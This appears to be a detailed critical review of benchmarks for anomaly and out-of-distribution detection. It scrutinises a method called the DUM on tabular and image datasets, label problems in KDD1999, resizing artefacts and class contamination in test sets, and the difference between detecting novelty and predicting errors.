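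| OptDigits | handwritten digits | zeros | 32.8% | 86.9 (LeSiNN) | 99.6 | 12.7 |
| MFeat | handwritten digits | zeros | 33.3% | 92.4 (LeSiNN) | 99.9 | 7.5 |
| PAMAP2 | body-sensor readings | set by activity label | 33.8% | 89.0 (rapid sampling) | 87.5 | −1.5 |
| PIMA | women tested for diabetes | those with diabetes | 34.9% | 71.7 (two methods) | 81.5 | 9.8 |
| Ionosphere | radar returns | bad returns | 35.9% | 95.1 (elliptic envelope) | 81.0 | −14.1 |
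| Wdbc | breast tumours | malignant (by count) | 37.3% | 88.9 (elliptic envelope) | 96.9 | 8.0 |
| Spambase | emails | spam | 39.4% | 61.4 (angle-based) | 83.4 | 22.0 |
| Arrhythmia | heart recordings | all but the normal class | 45.8% | 74.9 (REPEN) | 76.6 | 1.7 |

Wu and Goodman report that the DUM beat all ten baselines on 11 of the 14 datasets, but their results show ten wins and a tie on Record, where isolation forest and rapid sampling also reached 99.9. The DUM lost on CoverType, PAMAP2 and Ionosphere, and it came last of the eleven methods on Ionosphere.

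The headline margin also needs correcting. They report a 14-point lead over the next best model on Statlog, but that is the gap to isolation forest, which reached 74.8. The autoencoder was only 4.7 points behind. The largest lead is 22 points, on Spambase, which exceeds the "up to 14%" in their abstract. The smallest win, 1.7 points on Arrhythmia, is weak evidence because an AUROC near 77 from 452 patients has a standard error of about 2 points.

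Some of the baseline figures look like copying errors. Nearest neighbours, angle-based detection and REPEN have the same AUROCs on Ionosphere as on Isolet (93.3, 91.7 and 93.1), and the autoencoder's two scores differ by only 0.1. Nothing the two datasets have in common would explain this. Correcting the figures is unlikely to change which method scored best on either dataset, because the DUM has a perfect score on Isolet and the elliptic envelope's 95.1 on Ionosphere is not among the repeated figures. But the size of the DUM's lead on Isolet is uncertain, because without the four suspect figures the best baseline there would be isolation forest, at 84.6.

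The comparison also has fewer than ten baselines on the three largest sets, KDD1999, PAMAP2 and Record. Wu and Goodman left out LOF, the one-class SVM, nearest neighbours and angle-based detection on these sets because they took too long. One of the omitted methods, nearest neighbours, had the best result on KDD1999 in the 2013 study, with an AUPRC of 0.768, compared with 0.611 for rapid sampling.

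### When a third of the rows are outliers

Outliers make up at least 20% of the rows in ten of the 14 sets and less than 1% in only two. The DUM lost on one of those two and tied on the other. It led on both sets in between, modestly on Statlog and by a wide margin on KDD1999, whose labels have a separate problem.

Most of the baselines depend on outliers being rare. Rapid sampling works if the 20 sampled rows are all normal, since every outlier is then far from all of them. When outliers make up 0.4% of the data, as in Record, the chance of drawing no outliers is about 93%. In PIMA, where they make up 34.9%, the chance is about 0.02%, and a typical sample contains seven outliers. If those resemble the other outliers, the whole outlier class gets low scores.

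The nearest-neighbour methods have a similar weakness. The usual software defaults to 5 neighbours for the nearest-neighbour score and 20 for LOF. In a class of 200 similar zeros, a zero's 20 nearest neighbours are mostly other zeros, so it looks ordinary.

In 2013, Sugiyama and Borgwardt tested seven methods using AUPRC, on which random guessing scores the share of outliers in the data. On Statlog, guessing would score 0.097, and all seven methods scored lower, from 0.054 to 0.093. On MFeat, OptDigits and PAMAP2, six of the seven did worse than guessing, and only LOF matched or beat it. By most of these methods, the "outliers" in four of the 14 datasets were less unusual than the normal rows.

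A later benchmark, *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), compared 30 detectors on 57 data sets, including a version of Wdbc in which 10 of 367 tumours (2.7%) are malignant. In Wu and Goodman's version, 37% are malignant. Isolation forest had an AUROC of 99.0 on the *ADBench* version and 82.5 on Wu and Goodman's, the one-class SVM had 98.9 and 69.8, nearest neighbours 91.7 and 77.4, and LOF 89.0 and 53.7. A perfect detector could therefore beat isolation forest by only one point on the *ADBench* version. The protocols differ in other ways, because Han and colleagues scored held-out rows and resampled small sets up to 1,000 rows. But in a separate test they repeated each anomaly up to six times, and the AUROC of the typical unsupervised method fell by 16%.

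Common outliers probably affect the DUM less, because its objective rewards agreement with the majority. Suppose two-thirds of the rows are at the point (1, 0) and the rest are at (0, 1). In large bags, the objective is the squared length of the average bag mean. With equal variances, that mean is (0.67, 0.33) and its squared length is 0.56. If the network gives the smaller group four times the variance, the mean moves to (0.89, 0.11) and the squared length rises to 0.80. If it gives the larger group four times the variance instead, the squared length stays at 0.56. Training that starts from equal variances therefore tends to assign high uncertainty to the smaller group, even if that group is a third of the data and its members are identical.

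This would explain the near-perfect scores on the two sets of digits. It would also fit the poor result on Ionosphere, where nearest neighbours had an AUPRC of 0.931 in 2013, against 0.359 for guessing. The bad radar returns must be scattered rather than grouped together, and distances are good for finding such rows. PAMAP2 fits less well, since outliers are common there and the DUM still fell behind.

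### Baselines that changed direction

The two studies' results for the same methods differ by more than the choice of measure can explain. On MFeat, rapid sampling had an AUPRC of 0.245 in the 2013 study, below the 0.333 expected from guessing, but Wu and Goodman report an AUROC of 89.2 for it. On PAMAP2, its AUPRC was 0.268, against 0.338 for guessing, and its AUROC was 89.0. When a third of the rows are outliers, an AUROC near 89 implies an AUPRC above 0.6, so no single ranking of the same labelled rows could produce both scores.

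Something about the data, the labels or the direction of the scores must have changed. Sugiyama and Borgwardt divided each column by its standard deviation, while Wu and Goodman scaled it to run from 0 to 1, which affects distances. But none of the 128 baseline AUROCs in Wu and Goodman's table is below 50, while scores below 50 are common in ADBench. For example, LOF scored 43.3 on Spambase in ADBench and 54.3 on nearly the same version in Wu and Goodman's table.

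Reversing every score that came out backwards would produce this pattern, but it would require labels, which a label-free detector does not have. Wu and Goodman describe no such step, so this is only a possibility. It matters for the DUM because a learned uncertainty score can be backwards, as TaU's results on CLIP showed. Anyone who repeats the experiment should fix the direction in advance and report any scores below 50.

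### What KDD1999 measures

KDD1999 is the best known of the 14 sets, and Wu and Goodman single it out. Like Sugiyama and Borgwardt, they used the column "logged_in" as the outlier label, so an outlier is any connection whose user logged in successfully, whether or not it was an attack. Yet they describe the task as separating good connections from bad ones made by intruders, and suggest that the gain from 0.86 to 0.98 could make full automation possible.

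According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.fetch_kddcup99*, a function that loads the same data, attacks make up 80.1% of the full data set because its makers wanted many examples for supervised training. Among connections with a positive "logged_in" value, attacks make up 0.3%, or about 2,100 of some 700,000 connections.

The labels are therefore nearly the reverse of those needed for intrusion detection. About 99.7% of the "outliers" are harmless. The 4.2 million other connections labeled "normal" include nearly all of the 3.9 million attacks, so about 93% of the "normal" rows are attacks.

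The mistake seems to come from misreading the "logged_in" filter as a label for outliers. Sugiyama and Borgwardt cite an earlier paper by Yamanishi and colleagues for their rule. The scikit-learn documentation also cites a paper by Yamanishi and colleagues, but for a different procedure, which is to keep only the logged-in connections, where attacks are rare, and then look for the attacks among them.

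We can put a limit on how well the DUM's scores would detect attacks. At an AUROC of 0.98, a typical attack would outrank only about 2% of the logged-in connections, which are about 72% of all the harmless ones. Even if every attack outranked all of the remaining harmless connections, the AUROC for attacks would be about

$$0.72\times 0.02+0.28\times 1\approx 0.30$$

which is far below guessing. The rise from 0.86 to 0.98 means that the DUM is better than REPEN at recognising logged-in connections, and it is no evidence of better intrusion detection.

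The task may leave little room for improvement when the attacks are the outliers. ADBench contains a set called "http", apparently the web connections from the filtered data, with 0.39% attacks. Isolation forest reached an AUROC of 99.96 on it. Nearest neighbours reached only 3.37, which means it almost always ranked attacks as less anomalous than normal connections. This is probably because the attacks are near-copies of one another, so each has close neighbours.

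### Raw columns and default settings

For the results in the table, Wu and Goodman trained no encoder and fed the scaled columns directly to the DUM's small network. With this input, the DUM's formula as written may favour high values, however rare they are. On nine of the datasets, they also trained a SimCLR encoder and fitted the DUM to its embeddings. Seven of the nine AUROCs changed by about a point or less. AUROC fell from 99.6 to 95.4 on OptDigits and from 89.2 to 84.7 on Statlog, where the DUM's lead over the autoencoder shrank to 0.2 points.

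These results therefore measure how well a way of scoring rows works, and are only weak evidence about whether uncertainty improves a learned representation. They are some evidence against the view that detection depends mostly on the representation, since a learned representation did not improve detection here. But a table's columns are already features that somebody chose because they seemed informative, which is rarely true of pixels.

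Wu and Goodman ran most of the baselines from standard software libraries and describe no tuning for individual data sets. They withheld the true share of outliers because nobody would know it in practice, which is reasonable and should not affect a ranking. The autoencoder had hidden layers of 16, 8, 8 and 16 units for every data set, including Isolet with its 617 columns, while each of the DUM's hidden layers had 4,096 units. A larger autoencoder might have done better or worse, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the DUM's lead comes from its objective and how much from its size.

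There is also no AUPRC for the DUM, although Sugiyama and Borgwardt reported it for other methods on the same tables. It would matter most where outliers are rare. On CoverType, the one-class SVM had an AUROC of 93.7 in Wu and Goodman's test, but its AUPRC in Sugiyama and Borgwardt's 2013 test was 0.095. Guessing would score 0.010, so the ranking was better than chance, but most of the rows near the top were false alarms.

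### What larger comparisons found

Later benchmarks used many more than fourteen data sets, but none of the benchmarks described here includes the DUM. They therefore give only indirect evidence about it, through their results for the older methods it beat and the newer ones that resemble it.

In ADBench, none of the 14 unsupervised methods was statistically better than the rest over the 57 datasets. Two neural-network methods, DeepSVDD and DAGMM, did worse than the simple ones, which Han and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of tuning a network without labels. When they planted artificial anomalies of known types, LOF was best at finding rows that were unusual only compared with their neighbours, and nearest neighbours was best at finding rows far from all the others. With labels for just 1% of the anomalies, most semi-supervised methods, which also learn from the unlabelled rows, did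 better than the best unsupervised method. Most fully supervised methods needed labels for 10% to do so.

ADBench also includes stronger baselines for some of the datasets where the DUM did best. COPOD, a method that looks for extreme values in each column, scored 70.1 on ADBench's version of Spambase, which would reduce the DUM's lead from 22 points to about 13. On PIMA, the best of the 14 methods scored 73.4, still 8 points below the DUM. The protocols differ, so both comparisons are rough, but they suggest that weak baselines account for only part of the DUM's advantage.

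Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *MacrOData* that ADBench's anomalies mostly resemble random noise added to every column at once. Their evidence is that three detectors that look quite different but all suit that kind of anomaly, including the plain nearest-neighbour score, do about equally well on ADBench. They also find that some of its datasets are so easy that they don't separate good methods from bad ones, and others are so hard that every method is close to guessing.

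Ding and colleagues' own benchmark has 2,446 data sets. In 790 of them, the anomalies are events such as fraud, faults or failures. Another 856 data sets come from classification data, and 800 are artificial. They compared 14 methods by AUPRC and averaged the results over several settings of each method, so that no method benefited from lucky tuning. OutFormer, a network trained in advance on artificial tables, had the best average rank, 4.84. It takes some normal rows as examples and scores new rows without further training. Ding and colleagues include the makers of OutFormer, so an independent comparison would be welcome.

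An older method, an ensemble of Gaussian mixtures, came very close with an average rank of 4.88, though it was much slower. It models the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. LOF had an average rank of 6.20 and nearest neighbours 6.68. Most of the networks trained separately on each table did worse, including a contrastive method called ICL at 7.89 and GOAD at 11.17. Isolation forest, which did so well on the rare tumours and the web attacks, did poorly here at 9.56. In these tests the detectors learned from clean normal rows, whereas the DUM had to learn from data with the outliers mixed in.

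Other recent work reports similar findings for networks trained on one table at a time. *ICLAD* (2026) cites several studies in which deep models did not consistently beat strong classical methods, and notes that many deep methods get worse when the training data contains anomalies. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (November 2026) still counted isolation forest, nearest neighbours, LOF and the one-class SVM among the competitive baselines. In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025) think that progress has stalled, and blame the benchmarks. They propose grouping applications with similar characteristics into scenarios and choosing measures and methods for each scenario, instead of looking for a single best method for all of them.

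Against this background, even leaving out KDD1999, a lead of about 7 to 22 points on seven of the 14 sets would be remarkable if the tasks were typical anomaly detection. The tasks' unusual make-up is a likelier explanation for much of this lead than a general advance that later work missed.

### In defence of borrowed classes

Researchers use classification data because labelled anomalies are hard to find. Ding and colleagues searched half of a collection of 627 million tables for labels containing words such as "fraud" or "failure". Automatic filtering left 2,907 candidates. Only 1,300 of these were about anomalies, and removing duplicates left 790. Class labels are easy to get and usually reliable, and every method in a comparison is scored against the same ones.

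Ding and colleagues also defend such tasks on principle, arguing that a row from a class the detector has never seen is a fair stand-in for an out-of-distribution input. To build their own 856 sets of this kind, they chose a class with at least half of the rows, treated it as normal, and removed rows from the other classes until anomalies made up 5% to 20% of the set. They conclude that these sets are easier than the ones with real faults and frauds, and suit classical methods better. The evidence is weak. Their main measure sets the best method on each data set to 1 and the worst to 0, so a higher average may only mean that more methods finish close to the best. The average rank of nearest neighbours, a classical method, barely differed, at 6.51 on the class-based sets and 6.76 on the others.

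Several of the 14 UCI tasks are also useful whether or not we call them anomaly detection. People want to find spam, malignant tumours and diabetes even where these are common, and a method that separates these cases from the rest without labels has learned something about the data. But finding a hidden minority group is a different task from finding rare, scattered outliers, and a method that succeeds at one may fail at the other.

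Borrowed classes also let researchers control properties that they can't control in real anomalies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) varies how hard the anomalies are to tell from normal rows, how frequent they are, how tightly they cluster and how many irrelevant columns the data contains. The same approach would work on the tables used to test the DUM. Researchers could reduce each outlier class to 1%, 5% and 20% of the rows, draw the outliers first from one class and then from many, and compare the DUM with tuned baselines each time. If it still led at 1% with outliers from many classes, the results would support the claim that it detects anomalies. If it led only when all the outliers came from one large class, it would be better described as a way to find the smaller of two groups.

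## Do the image tests measure novelty?

In the tabular tasks, the detectors received the outliers mixed in with the other data. The image tests are closer to what an operator faces, because the DUM learns from one collection of ordinary pictures and then scores new ones. Its AUROCs on these tests reach 99.8 out of 100. The DUM may be detecting unfamiliar content, or only a simpler difference between the two collections, such as the method used to shrink the files.

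### Nine pairs of image collections

Wu and Goodman trained separate SimCLR encoders on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and fitted the DUM to each encoder's embeddings. They measured how well the variance separated new images from the encoder's training dataset from images in three other datasets. For every encoder, these included TinyImageNet, which holds small versions of ImageNet photographs, and the LSUN scenes. The third was SVHN for the two CIFAR encoders and CIFAR-10 for the SVHN encoder.

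All six baselines start from a classifier trained on class labels. The simplest uses the classifier's highest class probability. ODIN divides the classifier's raw outputs by a temperature before converting them to probabilities. It also nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to rise more for familiar images than for foreign ones. The Mahalanobis detector applies the per-class distance at several layers of the network, and residual flow replaces the bell-shaped distribution behind that distance with a more flexible one. The Gram-matrix detector measures how strongly pairs of features respond together and flags an image whose values fall outside the range seen in training. Rotation prediction also trains the classifier to tell which way up an image is, and treats difficulty with this task as a sign that the image is unusual.

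The AUROCs, multiplied by 100, were as follows.

| Training data | Foreign data | DUM | Class probability | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Residual flow | Gram | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 98.5 | 89.8 | 96.6 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 99.3 | 90.9 | 93.8 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 99.8 | 91.0 | 94.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 79.3 |
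| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 94.5 | 79.3 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 96.0 | 82.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 92.5 | 77.0 | 87.1 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 66.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 96.8 | 75.5 | 84.7 | 98.2 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 73.5 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 86.4 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 96.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 97.1 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 97.4 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 96.5 |

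The DUM beats the highest class probability and ODIN on eight of the nine pairs, and rotation prediction on seven. It loses to the Mahalanobis detector on eight pairs and to the Gram matrices on all nine. It trails the best detector by at most 1 point with CIFAR-10 as the training data, by 2.4 to 6.4 points with CIFAR-100, and by 2.6 to 13.2 points with the house numbers. Wu and Goodman call the DUM competitive with supervised methods, which is a fair description of the CIFAR-10 results but overstates the others.

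The baselines may have had another advantage besides labels. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports that the original ODIN and Mahalanobis detectors were tuned using test images, including out-of-distribution ones. Wu and Goodman based their baselines on published code. If that code kept this practice, the DUM performed nearly as well as detectors tuned with examples of the images they had to detect.

Wu and Goodman also tried a version of the DUM with one variance per embedding instead of one per coordinate. It scored 13 to 41 points lower on every pair, falling to 53.6 for CIFAR-100 against house numbers. They conclude that the separate variances hold useful information.

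The table has no label-free baseline. A nearest-neighbour score on the same SimCLR embeddings would have taken little compute, and without it we can't tell how much of the result comes from the learned variance and how much from the encoder. There is also no test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the usual near-OOD pair.

The results on damaged images are much lower. Over the 15 kinds of damage, the AUROC averaged 64.5 for CIFAR-10, 66.8 for CIFAR-100 and 78.9 for TinyImageNet. Frost on CIFAR-10 images was almost undetectable, at 52.4. The best result was 88.3, for one kind of noise on TinyImageNet. The encoder for TinyImageNet had trained on all of ImageNet, which may explain its higher scores.

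### A gap of 23 points on TinyImageNet

The DUM scored 99.3 on TinyImageNet with CIFAR-10 as the training data. A year later, Zhang and colleagues, including Wu and Goodman, reported 0.760 (76.0 on the same scale) for TaU on a test with the same name. Nearest neighbours on SimCLR embeddings scored 75.6 on that test. Either the DUM is far better than TaU, or the two tests were not equally hard.

One possible cause is the image files. Wu and Goodman took their TinyImageNet and LSUN images from the Mahalanobis detector's public code repository. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) examined the versions of LSUN and ImageNet released with ODIN, which were among the most popular test sets at the time, and found that a faulty resizing operation had left artificial noise in the images. The Mahalanobis repository probably distributed the same files, though Wu and Goodman's paper does not say so.

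To show how much the noise gives away, Tack and colleagues built a detector with no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$$

and scores an image by how far this total lies from the average over the training images. A row of pixels with values 10, 12 and 14 has a total of $4+4=8$. A noisy row with values 10, 20 and 8 has a total of $100+144=244$.

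With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, this score had an AUROC of 95.7 on the LSUN files and 90.5 on the ImageNet files. When Tack and colleagues made new versions with a correct resizing operation, it fell to 44.1 and 52.8, close to guessing. On the house numbers, which have no such resizing fault, it still reached 85.9, compared with 82.9 for nearest neighbours on SimCLR embeddings in the TaU paper. A detector can therefore do well on this standard pair without recognising what a picture shows.

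Wu and Goodman's own table contains a hint that the files affected the scores. Photographs from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet should be about equally novel to an encoder trained only on house numbers. Rotation prediction scored 97.3 on CIFAR-10 and 97.1 on TinyImageNet. The DUM scored 86.4 on CIFAR-10, which did not come from the suspect files, and 96.1 on TinyImageNet.

But noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. When Tack and colleagues switched to the corrected files, four label-free detectors lost 4 to 12 points, and their own method still reached 93.3 on the ImageNet images. The DUM also scored at most 71.0 on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, although that test used a smaller encoder.

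The encoders also differed. A simple classifier on the TaU paper's SimCLR embeddings got 77.5% of CIFAR-10 images right, while Tack and colleagues' SimCLR encoder reached 90.5%. TaU and its nearest-neighbour baseline may therefore have scored low because their encoder was weak.

TinyImageNet also contains some of the same things as CIFAR-10. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, removed 1,207 of its 10,000 test images because they showed CIFAR-10 classes. Suppose a detector reacts only to unfamiliar classes. It would rank those 12% of images like ordinary ones, so even if it caught all the others, its AUROC on the full set would be about

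$$0.88\times 1+0.12\times 0.5=0.94$$

If Wu and Goodman's files had a similar share of familiar classes, the score of 99.3 must partly reflect something other than the classes. Running the DUM on the corrected and cleaned files would show how much of the score remains.

### Familiar objects in foreign photographs

The same problem is larger on ImageNet, whose thousand classes cover much of what people photograph. For *In or Out?*, the researchers looked through 400 random images from each of 12 foreign test sets and counted those that showed an ImageNet object. The share was 59.5% in Places, a collection of scenes, 41.6% in SSB-hard, 25.6% in Textures, 4.9% in OpenImage-O, and 2.5% in a set of plants from iNaturalist. (SSB-hard is one of the two near-OOD sets on which the DINOv3 encoders did worst, but with only 200 ImageNet classes as the normal data, its share of familiar objects would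 be smaller.)

Some of these images belong to a foreign class that is a known class under another name. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has a class "hay". In others the known object is incidental, as when a picture of stripes shows a zebra, or a table knife lies next to a plate.

A better model can get a worse score when the out-of-distribution test images contain objects from the training classes. *In or Out?* shows a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A strong classifier recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, with high confidence, and this was scored as a failure to detect an out-of-distribution image. A weaker classifier recognised nothing, which was scored as a correct detection. On Places, a detector that accepted every image containing a known object and flagged all the others would have an AUROC of only about 0.70.

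Removing the contaminated images also changed how detectors compared. With cut-offs that accept 95% of normal images, the share of Places images wrongly accepted fell by 19.6 percentage points for the highest class probability and by 26.3 for the Mahalanobis distance. The original set had therefore understated the Mahalanobis distance's lead.

The replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 classes. The researchers inspected each image themselves and dropped it if they saw even part of an ImageNet object or were unsure. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes, as another manually curated set.

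Failures on NINCO are easier to interpret. The best combination of network and detector accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, mostly as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, mostly as bagels. A classifier with a fur seal class identified 92% of the same seals correctly, so the pictures contain enough information to tell fur seals from sea lions. Averages over a test set hide such cases, and *In or Out?* recommends reporting results for each class.

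It also recommends simple synthetic tests, such as plain black or white images, which a broken or covered camera might produce. The Mahalanobis distance failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. On the ConvNext network, it accepted every black image. Good results on natural photographs therefore did not guarantee that a detector would flag images from a broken or covered camera.

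### Tests built from a single collection

Researchers can avoid differences in source and resizing by holding out one or more classes from the same collection as the normal data and treating them as anomalies. This is still common. *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (November 2026), for example, uses ten versions of CIFAR-10, in each of which one class is normal and images from the other nine make up 5% of the data.

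The method fails if the detector's normal data includes the class that was supposed to be held out. In Balachandran's document benchmark, that data included the memos the detector was meant to flag. The detector he was auditing in July 2026 had an AUROC of 0.326, so it usually ranked memos as more normal than the normal documents. After he removed the memos and retrained the model, its AUROC rose to 0.911.

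Balachandran turned the symptom into a general test. If a model has trained on a class, a linear classifier with labels can separate that class almost perfectly, while a label-free detector fitted to the model scores the class as normal. He therefore flags a benchmark if the linear classifier scores at least 0.95 and both nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance score below 0.65.

To test this rule, he trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and built 52 settings with known answers. In 20 of them, he left the "foreign" classes in the detector's normal data, and the rule flagged 18. In another 20, he kept the same networks and classes but removed the foreign classes from the normal data, and the rule flagged none. The better detector's AUROC was 0.25 to 0.78 in the first group and 0.81 to 1.00 in the second. The last 12 settings used different collections as the foreign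 data, and the rule wrongly flagged one. The 52 settings share four trained networks, so they are not 52 independent tests.

He then checked 24 standard pairs, with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the normal data and other well-known collections as the foreign data. The rule flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, on one of the two networks, which he attributes to the difficulty of that pair and not to a mistake. This suggests that the usual practice of taking foreign images from another collection avoids this particular error. The check did not cover TinyImageNet or LSUN, and it does not test for resizing noise. Its sensitivity is also uncertain, because it flagged the original memo mistake in only two of five runs on the document model's embeddings.

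Another doubt comes from one of the 24 checks, which uses STL-10, a collection of photographs that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. If the classes are equally common, a detector that reacted only to new classes would score about 0.55. The better label-free detector scored 0.80 on one network and 0.77 on the other, and a linear classifier separated the two collections perfectly. The detectors must therefore have responded mostly to how the photographs look rather than to new classes.

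Even when the held-out class is absent from training, it may lie among the normal data. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, held out each of ten classes in turn and treated the other nine as normal. To measure overlap, they took each image's $k$ nearest neighbours and computed the average share with a different class label:

$$L_k=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}d_i$$

Here $m$ is the number of images, and $d_i$ is how many of the $k$ neighbours of image $i$ belong to another class. A value near 0 means that nearly all neighbours belong to the same class as the image. Three detectors scored the images (nearest neighbours, isolation forest and the local outlier factor), which makes 30 tests per row of the table. The detectors received either raw pixels or the compressed codes of a variational autoencoder.

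| Collection | Input to the detector | Neighbours from another class | Tests with AUROC below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | pixels | 24% | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | codes | 23% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | pixels | 76% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | codes | 79% | 50% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | pixels | 78% | 43% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | codes | 84% | 50% |

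In half of the tests on CIFAR-10 codes, the held-out class scored as more normal than the normal images. Reversing the score would correct those tests but worsen the rest, and an operator doesn't know in advance which class will appear. Ascárate and colleagues conclude that such splits test how the classes happen to be arranged in a given representation, and that a good result is not general evidence of anomaly detection.

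This conclusion depends on the representation more than they acknowledge. They argue that a better detector could score above 0.5 on every split without learning a general notion of what is unusual. But pixels and autoencoder codes separate classes poorly, and a contrastive encoder does much better. Tack and colleagues tested every ordered pair of CIFAR-10 classes, treating one class as normal and the other as foreign. The lowest of the 90 AUROCs was 0.670, with cats as normal and dogs as foreign. Having a single normal class makes this test easier, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the reversals are clearly not inevitable.

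Measuring overlap does not reveal the memo mistake either, so a benchmark's makers would need both checks. When Balachandran computed the overlap measure on his 52 settings, it distinguished the deliberate mistakes from the clean settings with an AUROC of only 0.52. The classes he had left in the normal data formed tidy clusters of their own, so their neighbours mostly had the right label.

### What OpenOOD standardised

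Yang and colleagues built OpenOOD because published results were hard to compare. Some researchers reported only the test sets on which their method did well, and those who used the same test sets prepared the images differently. Some benchmarks were so easy that scores exceeded 99%, and the team saw little value in a rise from 99.2% to 99.4%. By that standard, the DUM's scores of 98.5 to 99.8 with CIFAR-10 can't be used to rank it against the best supervised detectors.

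The first version put 35 methods and nine benchmarks into one code base and divided foreign data into near-OOD and far-OOD sets. Yang and colleagues found that simple preprocessing of the training images could achieve the best scores. Methods that add a score to an already trained classifier were generally no worse than methods that need special training, and training with extra foreign images did not clearly help.

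*OpenOOD v1.5* enlarged the ImageNet comparison and corrected a serious flaw in the first version, where some out-of-distribution classes used for training also appeared in the test. This overlap turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Version 1.5 keeps those classes apart and provides separate out-of-distribution images for choosing a method's settings, so nobody has to tune on the test data. Still, no method was best overall, though data augmentation generally helped.

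The new version also added a "full-spectrum" test, in which the normal data include unfamiliar-looking images of known classes, such as a blurry dog. A detector must accept the blurry dog and still reject a new class. This was difficult for every method, as one would expect if detectors respond partly to appearance.

Under the paper's formal definition, which applies to the whole input, a source is out-of-distribution if nearly all of its probability falls in a region where the training source has almost none. Blurry dogs would qualify if the training source never produced any, but OpenOOD counts them as normal because their label is known.

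The project's code and leaderboard are public, and researchers still use its components in 2026. Balachandran took his 24 pairs from them, and Barkley and colleagues' hardest image tests combine the same 200 ImageNet classes with the same two near-OOD sets. But version 1.5 includes SSB-hard and Textures, even though both contain familiar objects. For ImageNet, it also classifies sets as "near" based on how badly detectors do on them. SSB-hard may therefore have become a near-OOD set partly because so many of its images are not foreign.

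### Separating new content from new appearance

Images from other collections differ from the training data in appearance as well as content, while classes from the same collection may overlap. A design that varies appearance and content separately would avoid this trade-off. It needs four groups of images: known and new classes from the training source, and known and new classes from another source.

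CIFAR-10 and STL-10 already come close to providing a test that separates new content from new appearance. They share nine classes, and the tenth is frogs in CIFAR-10 and monkeys in STL-10. Researchers could train a label-free encoder on the nine shared classes of CIFAR-10 and shrink all STL-10 images with a correct resizing operation. Unseen CIFAR-10 images of the shared classes would be the normal data. CIFAR-10 frogs would then test for new content alone, the shared classes of STL-10 for new appearance alone, and STL-10 monkeys for both at once. Two new classes are too few for a firm result, so researchers would have to repeat the design with many held-out classes and with hand-checked photographs like those in NINCO.

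The DUM, TaU, nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance should all score the same images on the same frozen encoder, with the pixel-smoothness score as a minimum to beat. If the DUM detected the frogs clearly better than the distances did, learned uncertainty would be helping detection. If all four methods performed similarly and improved together with a better encoder, detection would depend mostly on the representation. If the detectors flagged familiar cats and trucks from STL-10 more readily than frogs from CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' objection would hold for this kind of data. The scores would mostly measure where a picture came from, and a classifier might label many of the flagged pictures correctly.

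## Does a high score predict that the model will be wrong?

Most operators care about a model's errors, and an unusual input often doesn't cause one. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an imaginary classifier that tells apes from bears. A version of that example has four cases.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
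|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | a clear photograph of a known kind of ape | a bear half hidden by a tree, labelled "ape" |
| Unfamiliar input | a kind of ape absent from training, labelled "ape" | a meerkat, for which neither label is right |

An ideal detector of unusual inputs and an ideal predictor of errors would both flag the meerkat, but only the detector would flag the new kind of ape, and only the error predictor would flag the hidden bear.

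How much this matters depends on how often the classifier fails on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that a tenth of all inputs are unfamiliar, that the classifier gets 5% of the familiar ones wrong, and that a detector separates the two groups perfectly. If the unfamiliar inputs all belong to new classes, the classifier gets every one of them wrong, and the detector ranks a random error above a random correct answer 84% of the time, counting ties as half. If the unfamiliar inputs are scans from a new machine, and the classifier misreads 10% of them, the figure is 54%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

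### Measuring failure prediction

For failure prediction, AUROC compares the scores of wrong answers with those of right ones, instead of anomalies with normal items. Another measure is the error rate on the inputs the system still answers after it refuses the most uncertain ones, for example by passing them to a person. The share of inputs it still answers is called coverage.

Suppose classifier A answers ten inputs and gets two wrong. Ranked from most to least uncertain, its answers are wrong, right, wrong, and then seven right. The wrong answer ranks higher in 15 of the 16 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 0.94. The error rate is 20% with no refusals. If the classifier refuses the most uncertain inputs first, the error rate falls to 11% after one refusal, rises to 12.5% after two because the second refused answer was right, and reaches zero after three.

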